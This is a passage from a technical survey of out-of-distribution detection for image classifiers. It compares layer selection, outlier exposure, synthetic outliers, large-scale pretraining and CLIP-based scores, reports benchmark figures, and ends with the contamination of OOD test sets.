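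These four datasets mostly test covariate shift, because they contain familiar ImageNet classes in new photographs, corrupted images or different styles. For one transformer, EVA02-S14, greater sensitivity to such changes made new classes harder to detect. Its AUROC rose from 0.752 to 0.893 on ImageNet-C but fell from 0.884 to 0.821 on NINCO, which contains new classes.

MM++ does not train on OOD images, but the choice of two layers draws on OOD test results. Adding a third layer reduced the AUROC in those tests, and adding more layers sometimes raised it again.

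### A different set for each image

All the methods so far use the same layers for every image. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) train a small network, the router, to choose a set of layers for each image. Their system, Voyager, leaves CLIP unchanged. Every set again includes the final layer, and a set's score is the average over its layers.

To train the router, they need examples of images that a set should accept or reject. For each set C, they find the threshold $b_C$ that accepts 95% of ID training images and measure how far an image lies above it, relative to the standard deviation $\sigma_C$ of the ID scores:

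$$D_C(x) = \frac{s_C(x)-b_C}{\sigma_C}$$

The router learns to favour sets with a high $D_C$ for ID images and a low one for outliers. If an outlier has a distance of −0.2 with one set and −1.5 with another, the second set is better because it puts the image further below the threshold.

The outliers are pictures from Wikimedia Commons. The researchers choose their subjects with WordNet, a database of related word meanings, and exclude words that match or directly neighbour an ID class. They use neither the OOD test images nor their labels, but the router does train on non-ID data. The source of that data has a large effect on the average FPR95 with ImageNet as the ID data:

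| Outliers used to train the router | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Web images chosen with WordNet | 18.86% |
| Best of the other external datasets | 23.74% |
| Local crops of ID images | 26.71% |
| Other synthetic outliers made from ID images | 27.38% |

The best fixed set had an FPR95 of about 33.5%. Routing lowered it by 6 to 7 points even with outliers made from ID images, and using real web images lowered it by about 8 more. De la Jara and colleagues consider the router the main advantage, but these figures suggest that the web images matter at least as much.

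The paper also compares the router with the earlier entropy method's 30.70%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the router's main ImageNet experiments use the stronger GL-MCM score, while the earlier figure matches the result with MCM.

The detector also outputs the chosen set's raw score, although De la Jara and colleagues acknowledge that raw scores from different sets are not directly comparable. If one set usually gives ID images 0.8 and another gives them 0.3, sending an image to the second set can lower its score whatever the image shows. The router could therefore work partly by recognizing images that resemble its training outliers, rather than by finding the layers that best reveal unusual images.

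### The case for staying with the last layer

Using only the last layer is simpler because it requires no rule for selecting layers. It also avoids harmful combinations and noise from weak layers. In the opening example, averaging one useful layer with 11 useless ones would lower the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.581. The experiments show smaller declines of this kind, such as the one on BioMedCLIP when Rai and colleagues added more layers.

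The extra memory and computing time are a weaker objection to combining layers, because the network computes its intermediate layers anyway. On three CLIP models, storing and scoring them increased memory use by an average of 3% to 12%. MM++ needs about 55 seconds of preparation on a ViT-B/16, compared with 16 seconds for Mahalanobis++. X-Mahalanobis takes about 29 hours, but nearly all of that is fine-tuning.

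Using a better score on the last layer can also help more than combining layers with a weaker score. Meza De la Jara and colleagues tested CSP, which compares images with additional text descriptions as well as the ID class names. On CLIP's ViT-B/16, CSP had an average FPR95 of 17.51% using only the final layer, compared with 30.70% when they combined layers with MCM and 18.86% for the router. Adding intermediate layers to CSP reduced its FPR95 further, to 15.52%, but the additional text made the larger difference.

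## Experiments that train on outlier examples

CSP's additional text descriptions gave the detector information from outside the ID data. Outlier exposure also does this, but by training the classifier on images or texts from outside the ID data. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) named the method and tested whether it helps detect kinds of OOD data that the network has not trained on.

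### The outlier exposure loss

For a classifier with K classes, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\left[-\log p(y\mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p(c\mid x')\right]$$

The left term is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct label y of each ID example. The right term is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution over the K classes and the network's output for an outlier x′, which is smallest when every class gets a probability of 1/K. The constant λ sets the weight of the outlier term.

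Suppose a cat-dog classifier gives a training picture of an airplane 0.95 for "cat" and 0.05 for "dog". The outlier term for this picture is −½(ln 0.95 + ln 0.05) = 1.52. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 when both labels get 0.5. The detector can still be MSP, and if training reaches that minimum, the airplane scores 0.5 instead of 0.95.

Hendrycks and colleagues mostly took finished image classifiers and trained them for 10 more epochs with this loss. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, values that hardly changed classification accuracy. For the CIFAR datasets, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after the researchers had removed the CIFAR pictures it contained. The figures are average AUROCs over several OOD datasets:

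| ID data | Training outliers | MSP | MSP after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 0.665 | 0.906 |
| SST (film reviews) | WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 0.616 | 0.893 |

The outliers did not have to look like the test data. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers also became better at flagging emojis.

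Training on outliers also helped density models. PixelCNN++, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of only 0.158 against house numbers because it gave them higher densities than CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained it to give outliers a lower density than CIFAR-10 images by a fixed margin. The AUROC rose to 0.758, although the training outliers were natural photographs.

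### The added class and the density ratio

Another method adds a label K + 1, meaning "none of these", and trains the network to assign it to the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues found this less effective than outlier exposure. But in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of network in the same way and found that the two performed about equally well. They also proved that the two methods estimate closely related quantities.

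Under outlier exposure, the network has to give one output for a picture that could have come from either source. If the picture came from the ID data, the target is its label. If it came from the outliers, the target is 1/K for every class. The loss is smallest when the output is the average of the two targets, weighted by how often each source produces the picture. The weight on the ID target is

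$$q(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)+\lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the density of the training outliers. The ideal output for class c is then

$$p^*(c\mid x) = q(x)\,p(c\mid x,\text{ID}) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

Suppose λ is 0.5 and a particular cat picture is equally likely to appear in the outlier data and the ID data, which can happen because web pictures include cats. Then q is 1/1.5 = 0.667, and the ideal probability of "cat" is 0.667 × 1 + 0.333 × 0.5 = 0.833.

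An ideal network with an added class for outliers gives that class a probability of 1 − q(x), where q(x) is the probability that x is ID. Ranking inputs by q is the same as ranking them by the ratio $p_{\text{ID}}/p_{\text{out}}$, so the added class estimates this ratio directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the energy training of Liu and colleagues leads to the same ranking, and so does a plain discriminator trained only to separate ID data from outliers. Outlier exposure combines the ratio with the classifier's confidence in its label.

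If the training outliers have the same distribution as the OOD inputs that arrive later, this ratio is the reciprocal of the ideal score from the Neyman-Pearson lemma. We cannot estimate $p_{\text{out}}$ from ID data, and the training outliers only let us estimate their own distribution. In the earlier Gaussian example, a discriminator trained on outliers from N(2,1) would do much worse than chance against N(−2,1). For inputs that neither the ID data nor the training outliers cover, the loss does not constrain the output, so the score depends on how the network generalizes. Training on unlabelled inputs from the deployed system, as Blanchard and colleagues and Du and colleagues proposed, has a similar limit, because it covers only the kinds of OOD input that have already arrived.

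Including label confidence in the detection score can help when the training outliers poorly represent those the network will meet, but it can also hurt. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a network that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. Half the photographs show the side that differs between countries, and half show the common side. With poker chips as outliers, outlier exposure teaches the network to give each of the K countries a probability of 1/K for a chip. But 1/K is also the correct probability for the common side of a coin, so the maximum probability cannot separate the two. A network with an added class for outliers can separate them, because it gives the chip a high probability of "none of these" and the coin a low one.

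The choice between these methods mattered little in the experiments. Over five combinations of ID data and training outliers, the average FPR95 was 19.5% for outlier exposure, 19.3% for the added class and 18.9% for a discriminator that shared all but its last layer with a classifier, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary classifier.

Sharing layers also improved the classifier's own OOD detection when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. With OpenImages, a collection of about nine million photographs, as the outliers, the shared classifier's MSP had an average FPR95 of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier, even though the shared classifier's own loss had no term for outliers. The discriminator's task had apparently made the shared layers preserve differences that classification alone does not reward. Li and colleagues blame the lack of such differences for the overlap of dogs and cats.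 On CIFAR-100, however, the shared classifier was hardly better than the ordinary one (67.2% against 67.6%).

### Synthetic outliers

Some researchers generate outliers instead of collecting them. The simplest way is to add noise to in-distribution images, but when Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers.

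Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a method that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image generator trains against a second network trained to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The generator learns to produce pictures near the boundary between the classifier's classes, and the classifier learns to be uncertain about them. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC of MSP only from 0.881 to 0.896, while fine-tuning the same network with real web pictures raised it to 0.972. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 0.672, 0.693 and 0.779. The GAN method's inventors had reported better results, but they had tuned a separate network for each OOD dataset with samples from that dataset. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network for all the OOD datasets.

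Other methods create outliers as feature vectors rather than images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian to the features of each ID class and samples from its low-density edges. Non-parametric outlier synthesis (NPOS) does not use Gaussians. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with other detectors on ImageNet, using ViT-B/16 models. VOS had an average FPR95 of 41.3%, slightly worse than the energy score without outliers (39.9%). NPOS, which adapts CLIP, had an average of 37.9%, compared with 43.9% for maximum concept matching on unchanged CLIP.

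Outliers made from ID features place $p_{\text{out}}$ in a shell around the ID classes. This may be a reasonable guess, but it contains no information about which OOD inputs will arrive. The router of De la Jara and colleagues also did much better when trained with web pictures than with outliers made from ID images.

### Repainting ID photographs

A generator trained on web data can add outside information. The 2025 paper by Li, Jiang and colleagues proposes a method of this kind, SynOOD, which turns ID photographs into outliers in three steps:

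1. LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, lists what a photograph contains besides its main subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, a tourist, a leaf and a railing.
2. Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, repaints the photograph with this list as its prompt.
3. A ResNet-50 computes the energy score of the new picture. The method uses the gradient of this score to adjust the generator's starting noise and paints the picture again. Three rounds of this are meant to bring the picture close to the boundary between ID and OOD.

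One of the published examples turns lipsticks into flowers in the same setting. SynOOD then uses these pictures to fine-tune a detector called NegLabel, which compares an image with ImageNet's class names and with about 11,000 words for other things. If sim adds up CLIP's similarities between the image and a list of words, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\text{sim}(x,\text{ID classes})}{\text{sim}(x,\text{ID classes})+\text{sim}(x,\text{other words})}$$

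An image with a total similarity of 6 to the ID classes and 2 to the other words would score 0.75. The other words act like thousands of added classes. SynOOD matches each synthetic picture with one of these words, then trains a small layer on top of CLIP's image encoder to bring the picture and its word closer. In a separate stage, it adjusts the text vectors of about half the words.

With ImageNet as the ID data and 50,000 synthetic pictures, the FPR95 values on ViT-B/16 were:

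| OOD data | NegLabel | SynOOD |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.57% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 20.46% |
| Places | 35.59% | 12.12% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 22.94% |
| Average | 25.40% | 14.27% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from Places and Textures. Detection did not improve on SUN, even though it consists of scenes, like Places. The average is 3 points better than with CSP, but only about 1 point better than with CSP using intermediate layers.

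In an ablation, the generator painted pictures directly from the outside words instead of repainting an ID photograph, and the average FPR95 was 21.93%. This suggests that repainting accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain over NegLabel.

SynOOD helped less on near-OOD inputs, which its pictures are meant to imitate, than on far-OOD inputs. FPR95 fell from 74.7% to 71.7% on OpenOOD's near-OOD datasets and from 25.7% to 17.1% on its far-OOD datasets. SynOOD's near-OOD AUROC was 0.776, while four detectors without this fine-tuning scored between 0.790 and 0.822. However, those four used models trained on all 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, whereas SynOOD adapted CLIP with 50,000 of them.

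### Tests against outlier exposure and the added class

Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The outliers came from TIN-597, an image set that OpenOOD v1.5 provides for this purpose. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six semantic-shift datasets, which included CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. It did not help on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look very different from photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that features that help detect one kind of OOD input often don't help detect another.

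They also measured how well the networks recognized CIFAR-10's classes under covariate shift, using pictures of the same classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these pictures by over 10% and also reduced accuracy on ordinary ID pictures. A system that should recognize a dog in fog would then detect outliers better but mislabel more pictures.

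The loss does not have to lower classification accuracy. In the ideal output, outlier exposure adds the same amount, (1 − q)/K, to every class, so the most probable class stays the same, but its lead shrinks. Suppose a foggy picture is 90% likely to be a cat if it is ID, and q is only 0.1 because the picture looks more like the outliers than the clear ID pictures. The ideal output is then 0.54 for "cat" and 0.46 for "dog", and a small error in the network can reverse the order.

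Results on ordinary ID pictures vary between experiments. In the CIFAR-10 test with OpenImages, Bitterwolf and colleagues measured 95.1% accuracy with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.2% in both cases. Outlier exposure therefore does not always reduce a classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, though these networks used a different architecture and different outliers from those of Li and colleagues. But accuracy on ordinary test pictures is weak evidence of accuracy in fog, so these results do not resolve the objection about covariate shift.

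Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of the added class, "none of these". They then tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes. The network put bottles and cans in the added class because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there. Porcupines were the only animals in its training data, so it had no examples of animals in the added class.

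This is a severe test because it uses only two outlier classes, fewer than anyone would choose when building a dependable detector. Li and colleagues accept that an "anything else" class can work if its examples represent the OOD inputs the detector will encounter, but they consider this unrealistic for tasks such as autonomous driving, where each unfamiliar object may be different.

### Do broad outliers transfer?

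A common argument is that training on outliers helps a detector recognize new kinds of OOD input if the outliers are varied enough. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from 10, 30 or 50 of CIFAR-100's classes. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector catches most OOD inputs with few false alarms. It rose from 78.5% with 10 classes to 85.1% with 30, but only to 85.3% with 50. The number of pictures mattered less. The experiments often used only about 1% of a set of 80 million web pictures, and using just 50,000 made detection negligibly worse.

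Bitterwolf and colleagues made a broader comparison by training the same kind of network with different outliers. The averages below are FPR95 over six or seven test sets, which include two kinds of artificial noise but exclude the training outliers. The two right-hand columns show results on the other CIFAR dataset, a near-OOD test.

| ID data and training outliers | Average, ordinary classifier | Average, outlier exposure | Other CIFAR, ordinary classifier | Other CIFAR, outlier exposure |
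|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OpenImages | 53.0% | 15.2% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Tiny Images | 64.6% | 8.3% | 62.9% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 66.4% | 63.7% | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100, OpenImages | 67.6% | 35.0% | 80.6% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny Images | 82.3% | 34.9% | 82.0% | 79.8% |

(The published results for the ordinary classifier in the house-number test appear to be under the wrong column headings. The 66.4% is the average after matching them to the right datasets.)

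Training with house numbers as the outliers taught the network to reject almost every house number but improved little on anything else. With the two broad collections, the averages fell sharply. Some of this drop may have occurred because the training outliers included images similar to the test outliers. One test set was photographs of faces, and a collection as large as OpenImages probably contains many faces. But OpenImages does not contain artificial noise, and a CIFAR-10 network trained with OpenImages rejected all of the noise images, whereas the ordinary classifier accepted 18% of one kind and 66% of the other. Li and colleagues' claim that an added class works only when the test outliers resemble the training outliers is therefore too strong as a general rule.

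Their doubts are better supported for near-OOD inputs. With OpenImages as the outliers, FPR95 on the other CIFAR dataset improved by only 6 points for one network and got worse for the other. The only large near-OOD improvement, from 62.9% to 26.1%, came with Tiny Images, the collection from which both CIFAR datasets were taken. The researchers had removed the CIFAR pictures, but the outliers still came from the same pool as the test pictures. On CIFAR-100, even Tiny Images improved FPR95 by only about 2 points.

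Varied outliers do not help if an irrelevant cue distinguishes them from the ID data. When Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank the outliers with a different interpolation method from the one used for the ID pictures, the discriminator separated the two sets perfectly in training but did not generalize to any of the test datasets. In text, Hendrycks and colleagues got better detectors after processing the outliers to resemble the ID data more closely. Concentrating training on the outliers that were hardest to detect improved detection of the most difficult OOD inputs but made the network slightly worse at detecting noise.

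An engineer can remove such cues and choose a broad collection of outliers without knowing which OOD inputs will arrive. Choosing outliers for near-OOD inputs requires more specific knowledge. A hospital that expects scans of the wrong body part can collect some as outliers, but the CIFAR results give little reason to expect that training on them will also teach the network to flag a rare disease.

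## Comparisons of models trained on more and broader data

Whether more training data helps a model detect outliers its designer could not predict depends on the kind of data. Adding more photographs of the same classes, such as cats and dogs, does not reliably improve detection and can make some detectors worse. Starting with a network pretrained on photographs of nearly everything often helps a great deal, though it is less clear why.

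### More samples of the same classes

In theory, extra in-distribution samples help a nearest-neighbour detector with a fixed radius, because it wrongly rejects fewer new cats and dogs. But they can hurt a detector that relies on uncertainty about the model's weights. This happened with Li and colleagues' Bayesian linear layer, which averages the predictions of many plausible sets of weights.

Suppose the layer classifies images as "dog" or "truck", and its average logit difference in favour of "dog" is 4, both for a real dog and for an unfamiliar animal. With little training data, this difference varies little across plausible weights for the dog (a standard deviation of 0.5) but widely for the other animal (a standard deviation of 4). The averaged probability of "dog" is then about 0.98 for the dog and 0.81 for the other animal, so a threshold can separate them. A hundred times as much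 data shrinks both standard deviations about tenfold, and the probabilities become 0.982 and 0.980.

Li and colleagues consider the limiting case of unlimited ID data, where no uncertainty about the model's weights would remain. If that uncertainty measured whether an input is OOD, no input could be OOD in this case, which is absurd.

The experiment does not show that more data harms detectors in general. The Bayesian layer lost its advantage over an ordinary layer with a single set of weights, but it did not perform worse than that layer. The features were also held fixed, whereas training a whole network on more in-distribution images could change them, for better or worse.

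### Pretraining on other classes

The best-known evidence for broad pretraining comes from Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a near-OOD test on which the best earlier AUROC was about 0.85. They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. The detectors were the ordinary MSP and Mahalanobis scores:

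| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 0.812 | 0.817 |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.6% | 0.837 | 0.901 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| ViT-B/16 with a ResNet-50 first stage | 91.7% | 0.921 | 0.962 |

For comparison, Fort and colleagues sorted 3,780 CIFAR images by hand and reached an average AUROC of 0.959. The best network matched that score, though they do not claim it is the best humans can do.

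All five networks had the same kind of pretraining, yet the smaller ResNet scored below the earlier record. The wide ResNet-101 classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the plain ViT-B/16 but was worse at detecting CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. The gain therefore depends on the architecture as well as the data.

Results also vary by chance from run to run. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) repeated the ViT-B/16 experiment five times. The best run had an AUROC of 0.952, close to the published 0.955, but the average was 0.911 with a spread of 0.079. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the five runs were much more consistent, averaging 0.980 with a spread of 0.003.

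Labels seem to matter too. Fort and colleagues compared a transformer pretrained without labels, using a method called DINO, with one pretrained with labels and stopped early to give it about the same accuracy. The AUROC was 0.888 without labels and 0.931 with them. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, but Li and colleagues list DINO transformers of this kind as trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. If that is true of this one, its narrower data could explain part of the difference.

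The Mahalanobis score did not use all the information in the pretrained features. When Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on those features with one example of each CIFAR-10 class as an outlier, the AUROC rose to 0.987.

### Detecting with class names alone

A model like CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, can detect OOD inputs using only the names of the ID classes, without any ID images. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced maximum concept matching (MCM), the score that the layer-combining methods later built on.

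On ImageNet, MCM had an average AUROC of 0.908 with CLIP's ViT-B/16 and 0.915 with the larger ViT-L/14. The task gets much harder as the list of class names grows, because an OOD image is more likely to resemble one of them. On the same four OOD datasets, the smaller model's average FPR95 was 0.3% with 10 ImageNet classes, 2.6% with 20, 32.6% with 100 and 42.7% with all 1,000.

Ming and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of the larger CLIP model. This raised ImageNet accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%, but FPR95 with MSP was 53.7%, compared with 38.2% for MCM without training. They present this as an advantage of MCM. However, the energy score on the same classifier had an FPR95 of 29.4%, better than MCM's, so training had not removed the signal for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and MSP was a poor way to measure it.

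An earlier experiment by Fort and colleagues shows how much CLIP's detection can depend on being given the right words. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, they first used only its class names, then added names for the OOD data:

| OOD data | Names added | AUROC, ID names only | AUROC, with added names |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | The ten CIFAR-10 classes | 0.695 | 0.947 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | "number" | 0.931 | 0.997 |

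CLIP could recognize the CIFAR-10 classes, but a detector that compared images only with CIFAR-100's class names used little of that ability. Adding generic labels did not solve this. When the researchers added a copy of each CIFAR-100 name with "the opposite of" in front, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 0.614.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, are more optimistic about prompts that do not name the OOD classes, such as "an unrelated object". Suppose a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to its closest ID name and 0.20 to the OOD prompt, while an airplane photograph has 0.25 and 0.26. The ID similarities differ by only 0.03, but subtracting the OOD similarities gives 0.08 for the cat and −0.01 for the airplane, which differ by 0.09. Lee, Cao and colleagues find that this kind of subtraction separates ID from OOD images better on average.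 They attribute CLIP's advantage over image-only detectors to the meanings it learned from captions. The detectors withstood image noise but were very sensitive to prompt wording, which the designer must also choose without OOD data.

### The kind of pretraining and the choice of score

Training with captions is not necessarily better than training on images alone. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained ViT-B models without fine-tuning, using ImageNet as the ID data. DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without captions, did best by a wide margin. With a nearest-neighbour score, its average FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures was 29.3%, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP, an image-text model. CLIP also did worse than DINOv2, although it was trained on more than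 twice as many images.

On ImageNet-O and NINCO, two datasets meant to be harder, the figures were 8.9% and 77.2%. Surprisingly, DINOv2 did better on the harder data. This may be partly because ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50, and such images need not be hard for a different network.

Models rank similarly on a related task, finding defects in photographs of manufactured products. *Foundation Visual Encoders Are Secretly Few-Shot Anomaly Detectors* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.961 with DINOv3, 0.952 with DINOv2, 0.878 with SigLIP and 0.790 with CLIP for detectors trained on one normal example. Fine visual detail matters more for finding a scratch than for telling an airplane from a cat, so this result may not carry over to detecting new classes.

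Further training on the ID data does not always help a broadly pretrained model. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four main OOD datasets. They attribute this to the large number of ImageNet classes, which makes the boundaries between ID and OOD data more complicated. Fort and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuning on CIFAR-100 helped. With one outlier example per class, the AUROC was 0.987 after fine-tuning and 0.887 without it.

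A pretrained model can also look weak in a comparison because the researchers chose an OOD score that does not suit it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best type of score depends on the network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best for near-OOD data. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of a feature vector cannot be reconstructed from the main directions of the ID features.

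Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier propose a way to choose scores without OOD data from the model under test. They measure how tightly a network's training features cluster by class, then use results from other networks to predict a shortlist of good scores. In a transfer from one convolutional architecture to another, this reduced the shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%, compared with always using the strongest single score. But the comparison is based on the best score in each shortlist, which can only be identified from OOD results, so a designer would still have to choose one score from the list or combine several.

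### How much error remains at larger scale

Li and colleagues agree that larger and more broadly trained models detect OOD inputs better, but argue that the improvement is too slow to solve the problem. Their main comparison covers twelve networks, from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet to ViT-G/14, a giant version of DINOv2. They used ImageNet as the ID data and ImageNet-OOD as the hardest OOD data. For each network, they compared the linear oracle with the best of six real scores.

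Even for the largest DINOv2, the oracle's AUROC was below 0.95. The real scores did considerably worse than the oracle at every scale. Larger networks preserved more of the differences between ID and OOD images, but closing much of the gap still required OOD data to select feature directions for the Mahalanobis score.

The FPR95 values for MSP show both the improvement and how much error remains:

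| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 54.3% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

With the best of the other logit scores, the last row drops to 44.8% and 33.2%.

The 5% figure applies to linear detectors on one network's features, so it is not a limit for larger models, whose features differ. A slow decline also doesn't show whether the error will eventually vanish, because differences of half a percentage point or less in the measurements can change the forecast. Suppose three models, each ten times the size of the one before, have errors of 11.25%, 7.5% and 5%. Each step removes a third of the error, so four more steps, or a model 10,000 times larger, would bring it down to about 1%. If the errors were 11%, 7.5% and 5.5% instead, the same kind of curve would level off at 2.8%.

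The twelve networks are an even weaker basis for extrapolation because they differ in architecture, training method and data as well as size. Still, the comparison shows that an engineer using one of these networks cannot assume that scale has already solved near-OOD detection.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), a newer test with stronger models, supports that conclusion. It uses 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that show none of ImageNet's thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The researchers tried 21 scores on each of eight classifiers. The best FPR95 for a ResNet-50 was 80.2%, compared with 64.4% for DINOv3-7B, a self-supervised model with seven billion parameters and a linear classifier on top. Eight image-text models did worse, at 87.0% or higher, with scores that use only ImageNet's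 class names. No combination in the study got below 51%, even with detectors that also compare images with words for things outside those classes.

These images are unusually hard because people had already mistaken each one for an ImageNet class. The training set probably contains similar mistakes, which would teach a classifier to label a Denison barb as an electric ray. The test is therefore a poor measure of how often DINOv3 would miss an ordinary unfamiliar object, but it shows that scale has not removed the hardest cases.

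There is less evidence about language. Fort and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretrained transformers detected OOD text better than older networks did. But pretraining can still leave a poor detector. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text and then trained to compare sentences. A detector using its logit scores still accepted most examples from a different task as in-distribution.

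### When the network already knows the "unknown" classes

Li and colleagues also plotted the AUROC of MSP against ImageNet accuracy for 54 models, covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. Up to an accuracy of about 75%, detection improved roughly in line with accuracy. Above that, models with similar accuracy varied much more in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC jumped for the best transformers and ConvNeXt models, which had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet.

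ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21k, so these models had trained on the source of the test images, with labels for the supposedly unknown classes. Fort and colleagues' experiment has a milder version of the same problem, because ImageNet-21k includes cats, airplanes and trucks, though not the CIFAR-10 pictures themselves. In both cases, the network may be recognizing a class from its training that the task leaves out, rather than detecting something new.

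Ming and colleagues see no contradiction here, because they define OOD by the classes in the task rather than by what was in the pretraining data. This definition is sensible for many uses. For example, the owner of a cat-dog classifier wants it to reject airplanes, even if it does so by recognizing them. Under this definition, pretraining works much like outlier exposure, with the web as the outlier dataset.

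The definition matters when the designer wants protection against things that no one has photographed or described. If a network rejects airplanes because it learned about airplanes, that is no direct evidence that it would reject a machine invented next year. Its broad features might still place the new machine far from cats and dogs, but a test on airplanes cannot show whether they do.

Broad coverage does not guarantee detection either. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes DINOv3's training data as covering all visual concepts on the web, along with ImageNet itself. If so, the model has probably trained on pictures of Denison barbs. But a score based on distances to ImageNet's classes measures only how close the fish is to those classes, and a network that represents the fish well can still place it near one of ImageNet's fish classes.

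A fairer test of novelty keeps the OOD classes out of pretraining. The closest example is a second experiment by Fort and colleagues, which used short DNA sequences from bacteria. The ID data came from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test OOD data came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters, using ID sequences and unlabelled validation data that included 60 other classes discovered between 2011 and 2016. They then fine-tuned it on the ten ID classes.

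The Mahalanobis AUROC rose from 0.648 with an earlier convolutional network to 0.775. This removed about a third of the error, whereas the best CIFAR result had removed about three quarters. The tasks differ too much to attribute that gap to overlap, and the switch to a transformer may account for some of the improvement in both. Still, the bacteria result is better evidence that pretraining can help with classes the network has never encountered. Much remained to be done, since a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar sequences would have flagged 68% of the familiar ones.

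## Audits of the benchmarks behind the competing claims

Keeping the OOD classes out of pretraining makes a test of novelty fairer, but the test images also have to be OOD in the first place. Many of the standard ones are not. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the datasets that researchers commonly use as OOD data for ImageNet. They counted the images that showed an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes, even in the background:

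| OOD dataset | Images showing an ID object |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-Hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these overlaps are visible in the class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others come from what individual pictures happen to show, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra among the "striped" textures.

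### What contamination does to the results

Contaminated test sets can penalize the better model. In one example, a vision transformer recognized a pole beside an empty desert road and gave it a high softmax probability, which the test counted as a missed OOD image. A ResNet-50 recognized nothing in the same image, so its low probability counted as a success.

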